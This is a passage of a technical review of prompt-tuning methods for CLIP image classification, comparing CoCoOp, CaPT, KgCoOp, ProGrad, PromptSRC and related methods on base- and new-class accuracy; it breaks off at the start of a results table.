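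CoCoOp's prompts also transferred somewhat better between datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained both methods on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested the prompts on the other ten datasets, where CoCoOp averaged 65.74% accuracy and CoOp averaged 63.88%. CoCoOp did better on every dataset except EuroSAT.

CoCoOp needs much more computation than CoOp. CoOp encodes its class prompts once per training batch, and only once in total after training, while CoCoOp encodes them all again for every image. With 500 base classes on ImageNet, a batch of 32 images would require 16,000 prompts, which is why Zhou and colleagues trained with one image at a time. Testing on ImageNet's 50,000 images, each against 500 classes, takes 25 million prompt encodings, compared with 1,000 for CoOp. Yao and colleagues report training times of 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp.

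### More parameters or less training?

The Meta-Net makes CoCoOp about 17 times as large as CoOp, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether size alone explained the improvement. They removed the Meta-Net and gave CoOp 60 context vectors on ImageNet:

| Model | Trained parameters | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 4 context vectors | 2,048 | 76.47 | 67.88 | 71.92 |
| CoOp, 60 context vectors | 30,720 | 76.16 | 65.34 | 70.34 |
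| CoCoOp | 34,816 | 75.98 | 70.43 | 73.10 |

The larger CoOp did worse on the new classes, so extra parameters don't help by themselves. But ImageNet is where CoOp had lost least to begin with, and the comparison doesn't isolate conditioning on the image, because CoCoOp also had a different training procedure. It made ten passes over the training images, whereas the scripts released with CoOp use 50 on ImageNet. If the 2022 baseline followed CoOp's original schedule, which runs to 200 passes on the other datasets, CoOp had up to 20 times as many chances to fit each image. (CoCoOp still made more updates in total, because each of its batches held one image instead of 32.)

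Shorter training alone may explain the ImageNet result. Farina and colleagues trained a CoOp prompt for about three passes over the training data, and it slightly beat CoCoOp on new classes (71.11% against 70.43%).

Comparisons by other groups point the same way:

| Source | Encoder and shots | Base, CoOp → CoCoOp | New, CoOp → CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ViT-B/16, 16 | 82.69 → 80.47 | 63.22 → 71.69 |
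| Yao and colleagues | ViT-B/16, 16 | 82.63 → 80.47 | 67.99 → 71.69 |
| Yao and colleagues | ViT-B/16, 4 | 78.43 → 76.72 | 68.03 → 73.34 |
| Yao and colleagues | ResNet-50, 4 | 72.06 → 71.39 | 59.69 → 65.74 |
| *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* | ResNet-50, 4 | 71.96 → 72.23 | 61.26 → 60.77 |

In the four comparisons where CoCoOp is better on new classes, it is worse on base classes. In the last one, it is slightly better on base classes but has no advantage on new classes. Longer training may explain this last result. *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* gives a single schedule for all prompt methods, 100 passes with four shots (50 on ImageNet), and the only exception it mentions for CoCoOp is the batch size. If CoCoOp did follow that schedule, it trained about ten times as long as in the original paper on most datasets, and image conditioning did not protect accuracy on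 new classes.

CoCoOp also gains base accuracy and loses new-class accuracy as the training set grows. In the ViT-B/16 results that Yao and colleagues list, going from 4 to 16 images per class raises its base accuracy from 76.72% to 80.47% and lowers its new-class accuracy from 73.34% to 71.69%.

### Replacing the image with noise

A direct test is to keep the Meta-Net and change its input. In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), from the group behind DePT, tried four alternative inputs and averaged the results over the 11 datasets.

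| Input to the Meta-Net | Changes with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One random vector | Nothing | Better than CoCoOp on base and new classes |
| Average image feature of all the base classes, or of all the new ones | Half of the dataset | Clearly better than CoCoOp |
| Average image feature of each class | Class | Better than the averages for each half |
| CLIP's text feature for each class name | Class | Close to the class averages |

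The random vector is the most revealing case because it is drawn once and stays the same for all images, in training and in testing. The Meta-Net's output is therefore constant once training ends, and a developer could add it to the four context vectors, discard the network and have an ordinary CoOp prompt. The final prompt isn't conditioned on anything, although Zhang and colleagues describe this version as conditioned on noise. Since it did better than CoCoOp, the information in the image can't be what makes CoCoOp work.

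The random vector also counts against another possible explanation, that varying the shifts during training makes the prompt work over a range of contexts, much as in sharpness-aware minimisation. The random vector produces the same shift for every image, so it doesn't provide this variation.

The remaining explanation is the way CoCoOp trains. Most of its lead over CoOp disappeared in the DePT group's reruns, where CoOp probably trained for only about ten passes. The other 2.41 points could come from CoCoOp's single-image batches or from the Meta-Net, which changes how gradient descent updates the context even when the Meta-Net's input is fixed. CoCoOp therefore seems to help mainly by limiting how closely the prompt fits the base classes, and it uses a lot of computation to do so. KgCoOp, which uses the same learned prompt for every image and keeps its text features close to CLIP's, is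 more accurate than CoCoOp on both base classes (80.73%) and new ones (73.6%), and trains as fast as CoOp.

Both kinds of image average require images of the new classes, and the class averages also require labels, so neither is a usable method and their good results are unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues built their own method on class names, which are available for new classes without any images.

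### CaPT: a different context for each class

Class-adaptive Prompt Tuning (CaPT) works as follows:

1. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the name of class i into a vector $e_i$.
2. A two-layer Meta-Net maps $e_i$ to a shift, which CaPT adds to every context vector: $v_m(e_i) = v_m + h(e_i)$.
3. The text encoder processes the shifted context followed by the class name, and outputs the text feature for class i.
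4. Training on the base classes adjusts the context vectors and the Meta-Net.
5. For a new class, CaPT puts the new name through the same steps.

CoCoOp applies the same shift to every class prompt for a given image, whereas CaPT gives each class its own shift and uses it for every image, so the text features need computing only once. Adding CaPT to CoOp lengthened a training run of 6,161 seconds by four seconds and increased the time needed to classify an image by 0.05 milliseconds, from 2.78.

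CaPT also changes the loss, because Zhang and colleagues argue that separating similar base classes too far damages the representation of new ones. For a training image of class i, they therefore reduce the score of rival class j in the loss by

$$s_{ij} = \epsilon \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

with ε = 0.31. The reduction is larger for a class with a similar name, so the loss pushes similar classes apart less strongly than dissimilar ones.

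| Method | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, ten epochs | 80.82 | 69.68 | 74.84 |
| With class-text conditioning | 81.35 | 72.94 | 76.91 |
| With class-text conditioning and the modified loss (CaPT) | 81.32 | 73.92 | 77.44 |

Most of the improvement comes from the conditioning, and the modified loss adds another point on new classes with almost no loss of base accuracy. CaPT raises both base and new-class accuracy over CoOp, whereas CoCoOp loses base accuracy as it improves on new classes. The CoOp baseline trained for the same ten epochs, so a shorter schedule can't explain CaPT's gains. CaPT's new-class accuracy is still 0.30 points below zero-shot CLIP's.

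The gain is also uneven across datasets. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp's new-class accuracy in these runs was 16.80%, and CaPT raised it to 34.17%. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose from 58.70% to 69.00%. These two datasets account for about three fifths of the average improvement, while accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and Food101.

Zhang and colleagues added CaPT to four other prompt-tuning methods as well:

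| Method | Base, without → with CaPT | New, without → with CaPT | Gain in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 80.58 → 80.75 | 66.23 → 72.86 | +3.89 |
| CoOp | 80.82 → 81.32 | 69.68 → 73.92 | +2.60 |
| ProGrad | 79.33 → 80.12 | 73.27 → 75.51 | +1.57 |
| KgCoOp | 81.08 → 81.50 | 73.28 → 74.47 | +0.85 |
| DePT | 83.64 → 83.99 | 74.58 → 75.70 | +0.78 |

The paper gives 2.60 as the average gain in H over the five methods, but that is the gain for CoOp alone, and the average is 1.94. CaPT helps most where new-class accuracy was lowest. With KgCoOp, new-class accuracy on EuroSAT rose by 15.16 points, which is more than the total gain over all 11 datasets. On the other ten, it fell by 0.2 points on average, with DTD losing 3.30. Class text seems to add little to a prompt already anchored near CLIP, except on EuroSAT, where results vary a lot between runs.

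DeCaPT, which combines DePT and CaPT, has a harmonic mean of 79.63. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the best earlier image-conditioned method, a Bayesian form of prompt tuning that scored 76.14 in their reproduction. DePT without any conditioning accounts for 2.71 points of DeCaPT's 3.49-point lead.

It is less clear that CaPT's gains come from the meaning of the class names. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with standard word vectors, which are learned from text alone, new-class accuracy was between 71.25% and 71.89%. That is better than CoOp's 69.68% but well below the 73.92% with CLIP's own text features, so the content of the vectors appears to matter. A control that gives each class a different random vector is missing, and it would show how much of the gain comes just from giving each class its own shift.

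### Borrowing the prompts of similar classes

Yin and colleagues go further and train a complete prompt for every base class, as CoOp's class-specific version did. Their method, Class-Aware Knowledge Injection (CAKI), can still handle new classes because it borrows prompts from base classes:

1. For each base class, train four context vectors on the images of that class alone, starting from "a photo of a".
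2. Store each prompt alongside CLIP's text feature for the class name.
3. For a test image, find the K stored names that match the image best.
4. Use each of the K retrieved prompts to classify the image among the available classes, and add up the predictions, weighted by how well the names matched.
5. Add this total, multiplied by a constant, to the prediction of an existing method such as CoOp.

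An image of a new class therefore retrieves the prompts of the base classes it most resembles. For example, Yin and colleagues note that cats and tigers have similar shapes and markings, so a context trained on one may suit the other.

CAKI was tested on the ten datasets other than ImageNet. With one image per class, it raised CoOp's average accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3% on base classes and from 72.8% to 74.4% on new ones, still below CLIP's 74.9% on new classes. With the standard 16 images per class, the gains on stronger methods are smaller. CAKI raised the accuracy of PromptSRC, which anchors prompts in both encoders, from 84.8% to 85.1% on base classes and from 76.6% to 77.2% on new ones.

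CAKI improves accuracy on both base and new classes. But it averages the predictions of several prompts, which often raises accuracy a little by itself and could explain much of a gain of about half a point. Yin and colleagues found that a shared pool of prompts worked much less well than prompts tied to individual classes, which suggests that the class-specific training also contributes.

Prompts that adapt to their input can still drift towards the training classes. *AttriPrompt* (2025) reports that, in a method that composes its prompts dynamically, the learned prompts gradually adapted to the training data, although the design was meant to keep them general. To counter this, it added a penalty on the absolute difference between the tuned text features and those of the original CLIP.

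## Keeping learned prompts close to CLIP's own outputs

The penalty that AttriPrompt adds is a form of anchoring. An anchored method trains on the labelled images as usual but also keeps some output of the tuned model close to that of zero-shot CLIP. CLIP supplies the targets, so anchoring needs no extra images or labels, and it adds no computation when classifying an image after training. The methods differ mainly in whether they constrain text features, predictions, the direction of each update, or the similarities between classes.

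### KgCoOp: holding the text features in place

KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization) uses the same prompt as CoOp and adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g(t_i) - w_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is CoOp's loss, N is the number of base classes, and $g(t_i)$ and $w_i$ are the text features of base class i with the learned and hand-written prompts, respectively. Yao and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 8.

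The sum covers only base classes, so the penalty protects new classes indirectly. If the shared context leaves the text features of every base class almost unchanged, it probably hasn't changed those of other classes much either.

Yao and colleagues also tried holding other things in place, with 16 shots and the ViT-B/16 encoder:

| What the penalty keeps close to the hand-written prompt's | Base | New | H |
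|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CoOp) | 82.63 | 67.99 | 74.60 |
| Context vectors | 78.84 | 70.67 | 74.53 |
| Predictions | 80.42 | 72.43 | 76.22 |
| Text features (KgCoOp) | 80.73 | 73.60 | 77.00 |

Keeping the context vectors close to their initial values lowers base accuracy twice as much as keeping the text features close to CLIP's, and it recovers less than half as much accuracy on the new classes. This is probably because the distance between context vectors doesn't reliably predict how much the encoder's output changes. A small move in one direction can change the output more than a large move in another.

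KgCoOp loses far less base accuracy for its gain on new classes than a system that chose at random, for each image, between CoOp's prompt and the hand-written one. To match KgCoOp's 73.60% on new classes, that system would have to use the hand-written prompt 90% of the time, and its base accuracy would fall to about 70.7%, ten points below KgCoOp's.

The penalty weight matters little once it is large enough, since H was already 76.86 at λ = 4, close to its peak at λ = 8. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the run with no penalty scored 75.38 when it should have matched the 74.60 reported for CoOp in the same paper's main results. The paper gives only H for each weight, not base and new accuracy separately, so it is unclear how much base accuracy falls with each increase in λ.

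The wording of the target prompt matters little. KgCoOp's best H, 77.00, came from a template that names the kind of object, as in "a photo of a [class], a type of flower". The bare class name gave 76.02, and "a [class] in a video game" gave 76.12. All three beat CoOp, so much of the benefit seems to come from restricting how far the text features move, whatever the target prompt is.

### ProGrad: removing the conflicting part of an update

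ProGrad, the method in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, changes the update instead of the loss. At each step it computes two gradients with respect to the context vectors. $G_d$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and $G_g$ is the gradient of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's predictions are from zero-shot CLIP's. ProGrad then updates the prompt with

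$$G = \begin{cases} G_d & \text{if } G_d\cdot G_g \ge 0\\[4pt] G_d - \lambda\,\dfrac{G_d\cdot G_g}{\lVert G_g\rVert^2}\,G_g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the dot product is positive, fitting the labels also brings the predictions closer to CLIP's, and ProGrad leaves the gradient unchanged. If it is negative, fitting the labels would move the predictions away from CLIP's, so ProGrad with λ = 1 removes the part of $G_d$ that would increase the divergence.

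If a prompt has only two trainable numbers, with $G_d = (4, 1)$ and $G_g = (-1, 2)$, the dot product is −4 + 2 = −2, so the two gradients conflict. The squared length of $G_g$ is 5, so ProGrad subtracts (−2/5) × (−1, 2) = (0.4, −0.8) from $G_d$, which leaves (3.6, 1.8), a vector perpendicular to $G_g$. The table compares how a small step with learning rate η would change each quantity under ProGrad, CoOp and distillation, which adds the KL divergence to the loss.

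| Update | Gradient used | Change in cross-entropy | Change in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | (4, 1) | −17η | +2η |
| ProGrad, λ = 1 | (3.6, 1.8) | −16.2η | 0 |
| Distillation with weight 1 | (3, 3) | −15η | −3η |

In this example, ProGrad keeps 95% of CoOp's progress on the labels without moving the predictions further from CLIP's. Distillation moves the predictions back towards CLIP's but makes slower progress on the labels. With 16 shots, ProGrad's default λ is 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the conflicting part of the gradient in place, so the divergence would grow by 0.4η.

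ProGrad constrains learned prompts less tightly than KgCoOp. KgCoOp's penalty pulls the text features back more strongly the further they have moved, whereas ProGrad only blocks steps that would move the prompt's predictions further from CLIP's. It blocks them only approximately, because the calculation assumes a small step and uses one batch of images. If a prompt starts with exactly CLIP's predictions, the divergence and its gradient $G_g$ are both zero, so the first update is the same as CoOp's.

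In the runs by Yao and colleagues, ProGrad scored 82.48% on base classes, almost the same as CoOp, and 70.75% on new ones, for a harmonic mean (H) of 76.16%. KgCoOp has lower base accuracy and higher new-class accuracy than ProGrad, but both methods score below CLIP's 74.22% on new classes. ProGrad takes almost four times as long to train as KgCoOp, at 22 milliseconds per image.

ProGrad did better in its own paper's test, which used ResNet-50 and four shots. It scored 73.29% on base classes and 65.96% on new ones (H = 69.06), matching CLIP's 65.91% on new classes. The number of shots doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in the runs by Yao and colleagues, ProGrad's new-class accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell only from 71.14% at 4 shots to 70.75% at 16. Training length may matter more. In the CaPT experiments, where CoOp trained for just ten epochs, ProGrad and KgCoOp were level on new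 classes.

The ProGrad paper tests the strength of anchoring only on classes that the prompt trained on. That measures what anchoring costs but not what it protects. These are average accuracies over the 11 datasets with ResNet-50, where zero-shot CLIP scores 58.77%:

| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 59.46 | 66.79 | 73.49 |
| Distillation, weight 0.25 | 61.09 | 67.74 | 73.39 |
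| Distillation, weight 1 | 61.52 | 66.52 | 72.01 |
| Distillation, weight 4 | 59.58 | 62.92 | 65.42 |
| ProGrad | 62.61 | 68.45 | 74.28 |

With one image per class, penalizing differences from CLIP's predictions helps, because one image gives little information about the class. With 16 images per class, the penalty no longer helps, and a weight of 4 removes more than half of CoOp's gain over CLIP. A weight that suits one amount of data can therefore be wrong for another. ProGrad beats CoOp throughout, although its strength, λ, also has to be set. On OxfordPets with 16 shots, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased accuracy from 87.06% to 89.00%, while on DTD, 0.9 worked better than 1.

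### PromptSRC: holding features and predictions in both encoders

Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, anchor a larger set of prompts. Their method, PromptSRC, adds four trainable vectors to each of the first nine layers of both the text encoder and the image encoder, about 46,000 parameters in all. The image features can now move as well, so the loss has to anchor them too:

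$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 10\,\lVert \hat f - f\rVert_1 + 25\,\lVert \hat w - \bar w\rVert_1 + D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p\,\Vert\, p)$$

Hats mark the tuned model's image features, text features and predictions, and the symbols without hats are CLIP's. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute differences over all channels. The target text feature $\bar w$ is an average over 60 hand-written templates, such as "a bad photo of a [class]" and "a sculpture of a [class]".

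PromptSRC also averages the prompts themselves. The final prompt is a weighted average of those saved after each of the 20 training epochs. The weights follow a bell curve centred on epoch 15 with a variance of 1, so epochs 13 to 17 receive about 99% of the total weight. This is close to stopping training a few epochs early and smoothing the result.

PromptSRC averages 84.26% on base classes and 76.10% on new ones, for an H of 79.97. It beats zero-shot CLIP by 1.88 points on the new classes. Khattak and colleagues added the components one at a time:

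| Version | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in both encoders, cross-entropy only | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |
| With anchored features and predictions | 84.21 | 75.38 | 79.55 |
| With averaging over epochs as well | 84.16 | 75.69 | 79.70 |
| With 60 templates as well (PromptSRC) | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |

Anchoring provides 3.59 of the 4.31 points gained on new classes, without lowering average base accuracy. Most of that gain comes from anchoring the features, which gives 74.99% on new classes even without anchoring the predictions. The largest effect is on FGVCAircraft, where anchoring raises new-class accuracy from 25.23% to 35.60%.

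Averaging over epochs mostly trades accuracy on one group of classes for accuracy on the other. Compared with bell-curve weighting, giving all 20 epochs equal weight would raise new-class accuracy to 76.47% but lower base accuracy to 83.50%, and their harmonic mean (H) would be only 0.14 points lower.

The benefit of the 60 templates comes almost entirely from EuroSAT, where new-class accuracy rose by 3.97 points. The average gain over the other ten datasets was about 0.05 points, and accuracy fell by one point on UCF101. EuroSAT results vary so much between runs that the templates may not help.

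Khattak and colleagues use the weights 10 and 25 on every dataset and report no results for other values, so it isn't clear how sensitive PromptSRC is to them. The full method also works on EVA-CLIP, a later model of the same kind, where it raised new-class accuracy from 74.96% to 78.68% and left base accuracy almost unchanged. Nearly half of the gain again came from EuroSAT.

### Anchoring classes outside the training set

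KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC all compute their anchors on base classes, the same classes whose text features must change to reduce the loss on labelled images. Computing a text feature requires only a class name, so a method can instead anchor any class whose name is known, even without images of it.

The Novel Feature Learner of Ma and colleagues does this. It adds the following term to the loss, with a weight of 1:

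$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(1-\cos(g(t_k),\bar w_k)\big)$$

The sum is over n classes that have no training images, and the target $\bar w_k$ is an average over 80 hand-written templates. For features of length one, each term is half the squared distance that KgCoOp uses, so the main difference from KgCoOp is which classes the penalty covers.

With ResNet-50 and four shots, adding the Novel Feature Learner to SubPT raised new-class accuracy from 62.30% to 66.91% and base accuracy from 72.57% to 72.96%. H, averaged over the datasets, rose from 66.37 to 69.32. Together, the two methods recover 8.16 of the 10.30 points of new-class accuracy that CoOp lost relative to CLIP. Most of the remaining gap to CLIP's 69.05% comes from EuroSAT, where the combined method is 17 points behind. On ImageNet, Caltech101, OxfordPets and SUN397, it is about one point more accurate than CLIP.

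However, the names in this test were those of the actual new classes. Ma and colleagues state that when the new names are known during training, as they are in the base-to-new test, they use them directly. Otherwise they draw 100 random names from ImageNet. The prompt therefore trained on exactly the names it would later have to classify, and the other methods in the comparison did not. An experiment on two datasets shows how much the choice of names matters:

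| Classes anchored | Caltech101, base | Caltech101, new | Food101, base | Food101, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SubPT) | 94.35 | 89.27 | 80.76 | 80.85 |
| Base classes | 95.09 | 89.12 | 82.35 | 82.15 |
| New classes | 94.77 | 92.10 | 82.20 | 84.14 |
| Both | 94.88 | 90.36 | 82.22 | 83.56 |

Anchoring the new classes beats anchoring the base classes by 2.98 points on Caltech101 and 1.99 on Food101, gaps large enough to change which method ranks higher in many comparisons. Part of the gain may come from anchoring any names outside the base classes, because Wang and colleagues found in their calibration experiments that general nouns from WordNet also raised CoOp's new-class accuracy by about ten points. A run with the random ImageNet names in place of the real new-class names would show how much of the gain depends on using the real names.

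A developer who knows the full list of classes but has photographs of only half of them could use the new classes' names in training. But the result no longer shows how a prompt handles classes that were unknown during training. Switching between CoOp's prompt for base classes and the hand-written prompt for new classes would also do slightly better, with an H of 70.5 compared with 69.8 for SubPT with the Novel Feature Learner (both computed from the average accuracies).

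Jung and Lee avoid the real names by asking a language model for substitutes. Their method, Similarity Alignment Regularization (SAR), works as follows:

1. Give GPT-4o the list of base classes and ask for 200 related classes.
2. Compute a text feature for every base class and every suggested class, averaged over several hand-written templates.
3. At each update, pick 64 other classes at random for each class.
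4. Apply a softmax to the class's cosine similarities with those 64, once with the learned prompt and once with the hand-written ones.
5. Add the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over all classes, to the loss.

These distributions are rows of the similarity matrix P, restricted to the sampled classes. SAR therefore constrains how the classes relate to one another but allows their text features to shift together, although training on labelled images still keeps the base classes' text features aligned with their images.

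| Version | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.35 | 66.61 | 73.65 |
| With similarities anchored | 82.46 | 71.91 | 76.82 |
| With targets averaged over several templates | 82.82 | 73.39 | 77.82 |
| With random sampling (SAR) | 82.79 | 73.75 | 78.01 |

This version of CoOp trails CLIP by 7.61 points on new classes. SAR recovers nearly all of that gap and slightly raises base accuracy. KgCoOp reaches about the same new-class accuracy but loses almost two points on the base classes. These results support the idea of anchoring mainly where the labelled images provide no information.

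SAR's comparison isn't fully controlled either. Jung and Lee tuned the penalty weight for each dataset, whereas PromptSRC uses the same weights on all of them. A language model given the 19 base breeds of OxfordPets could also easily name some of the other 18. It would be useful to know how many of the 200 suggested names were real new classes. Jung and Lee also describe TPR, which openly uses text descriptions of the new classes in training, so comparing new-class accuracy across methods requires checking which names each method has used.

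### How an anchored prompt can beat CLIP on new classes

Anchoring is limited because a perfect anchor reproduces zero-shot CLIP, which has an H of 71.70. Strengthening the penalty therefore moves the model from CoOp towards CLIP, and any improvement over both has to come from a penalty of intermediate strength.

A strong anchor also preserves CLIP's mistakes. *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* examined images that CoOp classified correctly and ProGrad did not, and found that zero-shot CLIP had also misclassified a large share of them. Using a prompt trained on the full dataset as the anchor, instead of CLIP's hand-written prompt, raised average one-shot accuracy from 62.61% to 74.14%. Nobody would have such a prompt in practice, but the result shows how much the quality of the anchor limits the tuned model.

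Even so, PromptSRC is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on new classes on average, and KgCoOp is more accurate on most datasets. The table shows each method's new-class accuracy minus zero-shot CLIP's, in percentage points. "Unanchored" is the model PromptSRC starts from, which has learned prompts in both encoders and is trained with only cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset | ProGrad | KgCoOp | Unanchored | PromptSRC |
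|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −1.48 | +1.82 | −1.64 | +2.59 |
| Caltech101 | −0.11 | +0.39 | −0.80 | +0.03 |
| StanfordCars | −6.26 | +0.15 | −3.42 | +0.08 |
| SUN397 | −1.18 | +1.18 | +0.15 | +3.12 |
| OxfordPets | +0.37 | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Flowers102 | −5.93 | −3.07 | −5.70 | −1.30 |
| Food101 | −1.63 | +0.48 | −0.92 | +0.31 |
| FGVCAircraft | −8.72 | −2.74 | −11.06 | +1.58 |
| DTD | −7.55 | −4.91 | −3.70 | +3.07 |
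| EuroSAT | −3.16 | +0.29 | +3.78 | +9.85 |
| UCF101 | −2.56 | −0.83 | −3.33 | +1.30 |
| Average | −3.47 | −0.62 | −2.43 | +1.88 |

The simplest explanation is that some of what a prompt learns from the base classes applies to the whole dataset, and that learning it takes only a small change. The clearest evidence is from ImageNet, where KgCoOp's text features rotated by only about 4 degrees, compared with 24 for CoOp's. KgCoOp still reached 75.83% accuracy on the base classes, keeping 84% of CoOp's gain over CLIP, and its new-class accuracy was 1.82 points higher than CLIP's. Most of CoOp's rotation evidently added little accuracy on the base classes and reduced it on the new ones.

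Turning a class's text embedding by 4 degrees can change its cosine similarity to an image by up to about 0.08. With 1/τ at its cap, an increase of that size multiplies the class's probability relative to a rival's by more than 2,000.

The first four rows of the table are the datasets where CoOp's context starts as exactly the words of the hand-written prompt. KgCoOp beats CLIP on all four. It loses to CLIP only on some of the other seven, where the hand-written prompt includes wording that the learned prompt's initial context lacks. On Flowers102, for example, "a type of flower" follows the class name, while KgCoOp's four vectors all precede it. KgCoOp may therefore be unable to match the hand-written text features exactly, however strong its penalty. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

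Stronger anchoring can also raise a text-only prompt's average new-class accuracy above CLIP's, but it lowers base accuracy. When Yao and colleagues added their penalty to CoCoOp and ProGrad, new-class accuracy rose to 74.75% and 74.72%, about half a point above CLIP's. Base accuracy fell by 2.51 and 3.84 points, and H improved by less than half a point in each case.

PromptSRC does not have this drawback, probably because it can also change the image features, as LoRA does. On EuroSAT, the prompts beat CLIP by 3.78 points on new classes even without anchoring, so what they learned was useful for both base and new classes. The 60 templates are unlikely to be the main reason for PromptSRC's lead over CLIP, because the version without them scored 75.69%.

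EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of PromptSRC's average lead over CLIP. Without that dataset, the lead falls from 1.88 points to 1.08. PromptSRC still beats CLIP on nine of the other ten datasets, though by less than a tenth of a point on Caltech101, OxfordPets and StanfordCars.

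## Giving base-class fitting and generalisation separate parameters

KgCoOp, PromptSRC and the other anchored methods train the same parameters both to fit the labelled images and to stay close to zero-shot CLIP. Marouf and colleagues argue that this sharing limits such methods more than the choice of anchor does, and they give each goal its own prompt. Several earlier designs also separate the two goals, either by adding a classifier for the base classes or by using different prompts for base and new classes.

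### Why one prompt ends at a compromise

Take a prompt $c$ trained on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(c) + \lambda R(c), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy on the base classes and $R$ is an anchor. Marouf and colleagues use one minus the average cosine similarity between the tuned and hand-written text features. If training converges to a prompt $c^*$, the gradient of the whole loss there is zero, so

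$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(c^*) = -\lambda \nabla R(c^*)$$

A small step $d$ away from $c^*$ changes the cross-entropy by about $d\cdot\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(c^*)$ and the anchor by about $d\cdot\nabla R(c^*)$. By the equation above, the first change is −λ times the second. Since λ is positive, any step that lowers one term raises the other, to first order. If the two gradients aren't zero, neither term is at its own minimum.

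Changing λ only moves the prompt to another compromise. Suppose the prompt is a single number θ, the fitting loss is θ² and the anchor loss is (θ − 1)². With equal weights, training ends at θ = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25. If each loss has its own parameter, both losses reach zero, with one parameter at 0 and the other at 1. But the model still has to classify with some value of θ, and mixing 0 and 1 in different proportions gives the same compromises as changing the weights.

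Marouf and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma therefore doesn't show that two prompts are better than one. Because a prompt has thousands of dimensions, a path between two prompts may pass through classifiers that no single-prompt compromise reaches. Only experiments can show whether those classifiers are more accurate.

The lemma is also about two training losses, and the anchor is only a stand-in for accuracy on new classes. On ImageNet, KgCoOp's compromise is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on both base and new classes. A different anchor can lead to a much better compromise. Wang and colleagues recovered most of the new-class accuracy that CoOp loses, using a single prompt and anchoring WordNet nouns instead of the base classes.

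### Opposed gradients and altered losses

Marouf and colleagues checked for this conflict in prompts trained with MERGETUNE, a 2026 method that continues training a finished prompt with an anchor. They computed the cosine between the gradients of the cross-entropy and anchor terms over the full training set. A negative value means the two terms pull the prompt in opposing directions.

| Dataset | Starting from CoOp | Starting from KgCoOp |
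|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

All eight values are negative, as expected, because the cosine must be −1 at an exact minimum of the two-term loss, whatever the anchor is. The values are above −1 because MERGETUNE's loss has a third term and training stops before it fully converges. The measurement confirms that these prompts ended at a compromise, but not that the compromise lowers accuracy. The size of the conflict also had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how much a second prompt later helped.

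A more useful test is whether a better loss can improve a single prompt. Marouf and colleagues tried seven changes to MERGETUNE on two datasets. The table gives the change in the harmonic mean H, and its first row shows an ordinary adjustment of the anchor's weight for comparison.

| Change | Caltech101 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning the anchor's weight | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Weighting the anchor by estimated importance (Fisher information) | +0.21 | +0.22 |
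| Penalising changes to the prompt's most important parameters | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Preserving CLIP's predictions along a path from CLIP to the tuned prompt | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Distilling CLIP's predictions | +0.40 | −2.37 |
| Lowering the anchor's weight during training | −0.64 | −1.46 |
| Preserving CLIP's predictions across two altered copies of each image | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| Choosing a mixing proportion for each test image | +0.12 | −0.72 |

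None of the seven clearly beats retuning the weight, even though each row reports the best of several settings. But the evidence is thin, because each result comes from one run and Caltech101 leaves little room to improve, with CLIP's H already above 95. All seven are also variations on one method, and none anchors class names from outside the training set, which helped a lot in Wang and colleagues' experiments. So the table shows that MERGETUNE is hard to improve by adjusting its loss, not that single prompts have reached their limit.

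### An extra classifier for the base classes

A model with separate parameters for the base classes needs a rule for when to use them. This is easy in the standard test because each list of class names contains either only base classes or only new ones. A design that relies on this separation should beat the harmonic mean (H) of 78.23 obtained by using CoOp's prompt for base classes and the hand-written prompt for new ones. With a joint label set, the list can no longer be used to determine whether an image belongs to a base or new class.

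DePT, which Zhang and colleagues designed in response to their channel analysis, adds a second classifier, or head, during prompt tuning. It works as follows:

1. Compute image and text features as in CoOp.
2. Multiply each channel by a trainable number and add another, with separate numbers for image and text features.
3. Train a linear classifier with one weight vector per base class to recognise the class from either kind of adjusted feature.
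4. Train the prompt on 0.7 times this classifier's loss plus 0.3 times CoOp's usual loss.
5. For a base image, average the predictions of the new head and the usual image-text comparison with the same weights. For a new image, use only the image-text comparison.

The new head can store what separates the base classes in its own weights, which should reduce the pressure on the prompt. The separation is only partial, since the head's loss also sends gradients back to the prompt through the text features. These are averages over the 11 datasets, using Zhang and colleagues' re-run of CoOp:

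| Version | Base | New | H |
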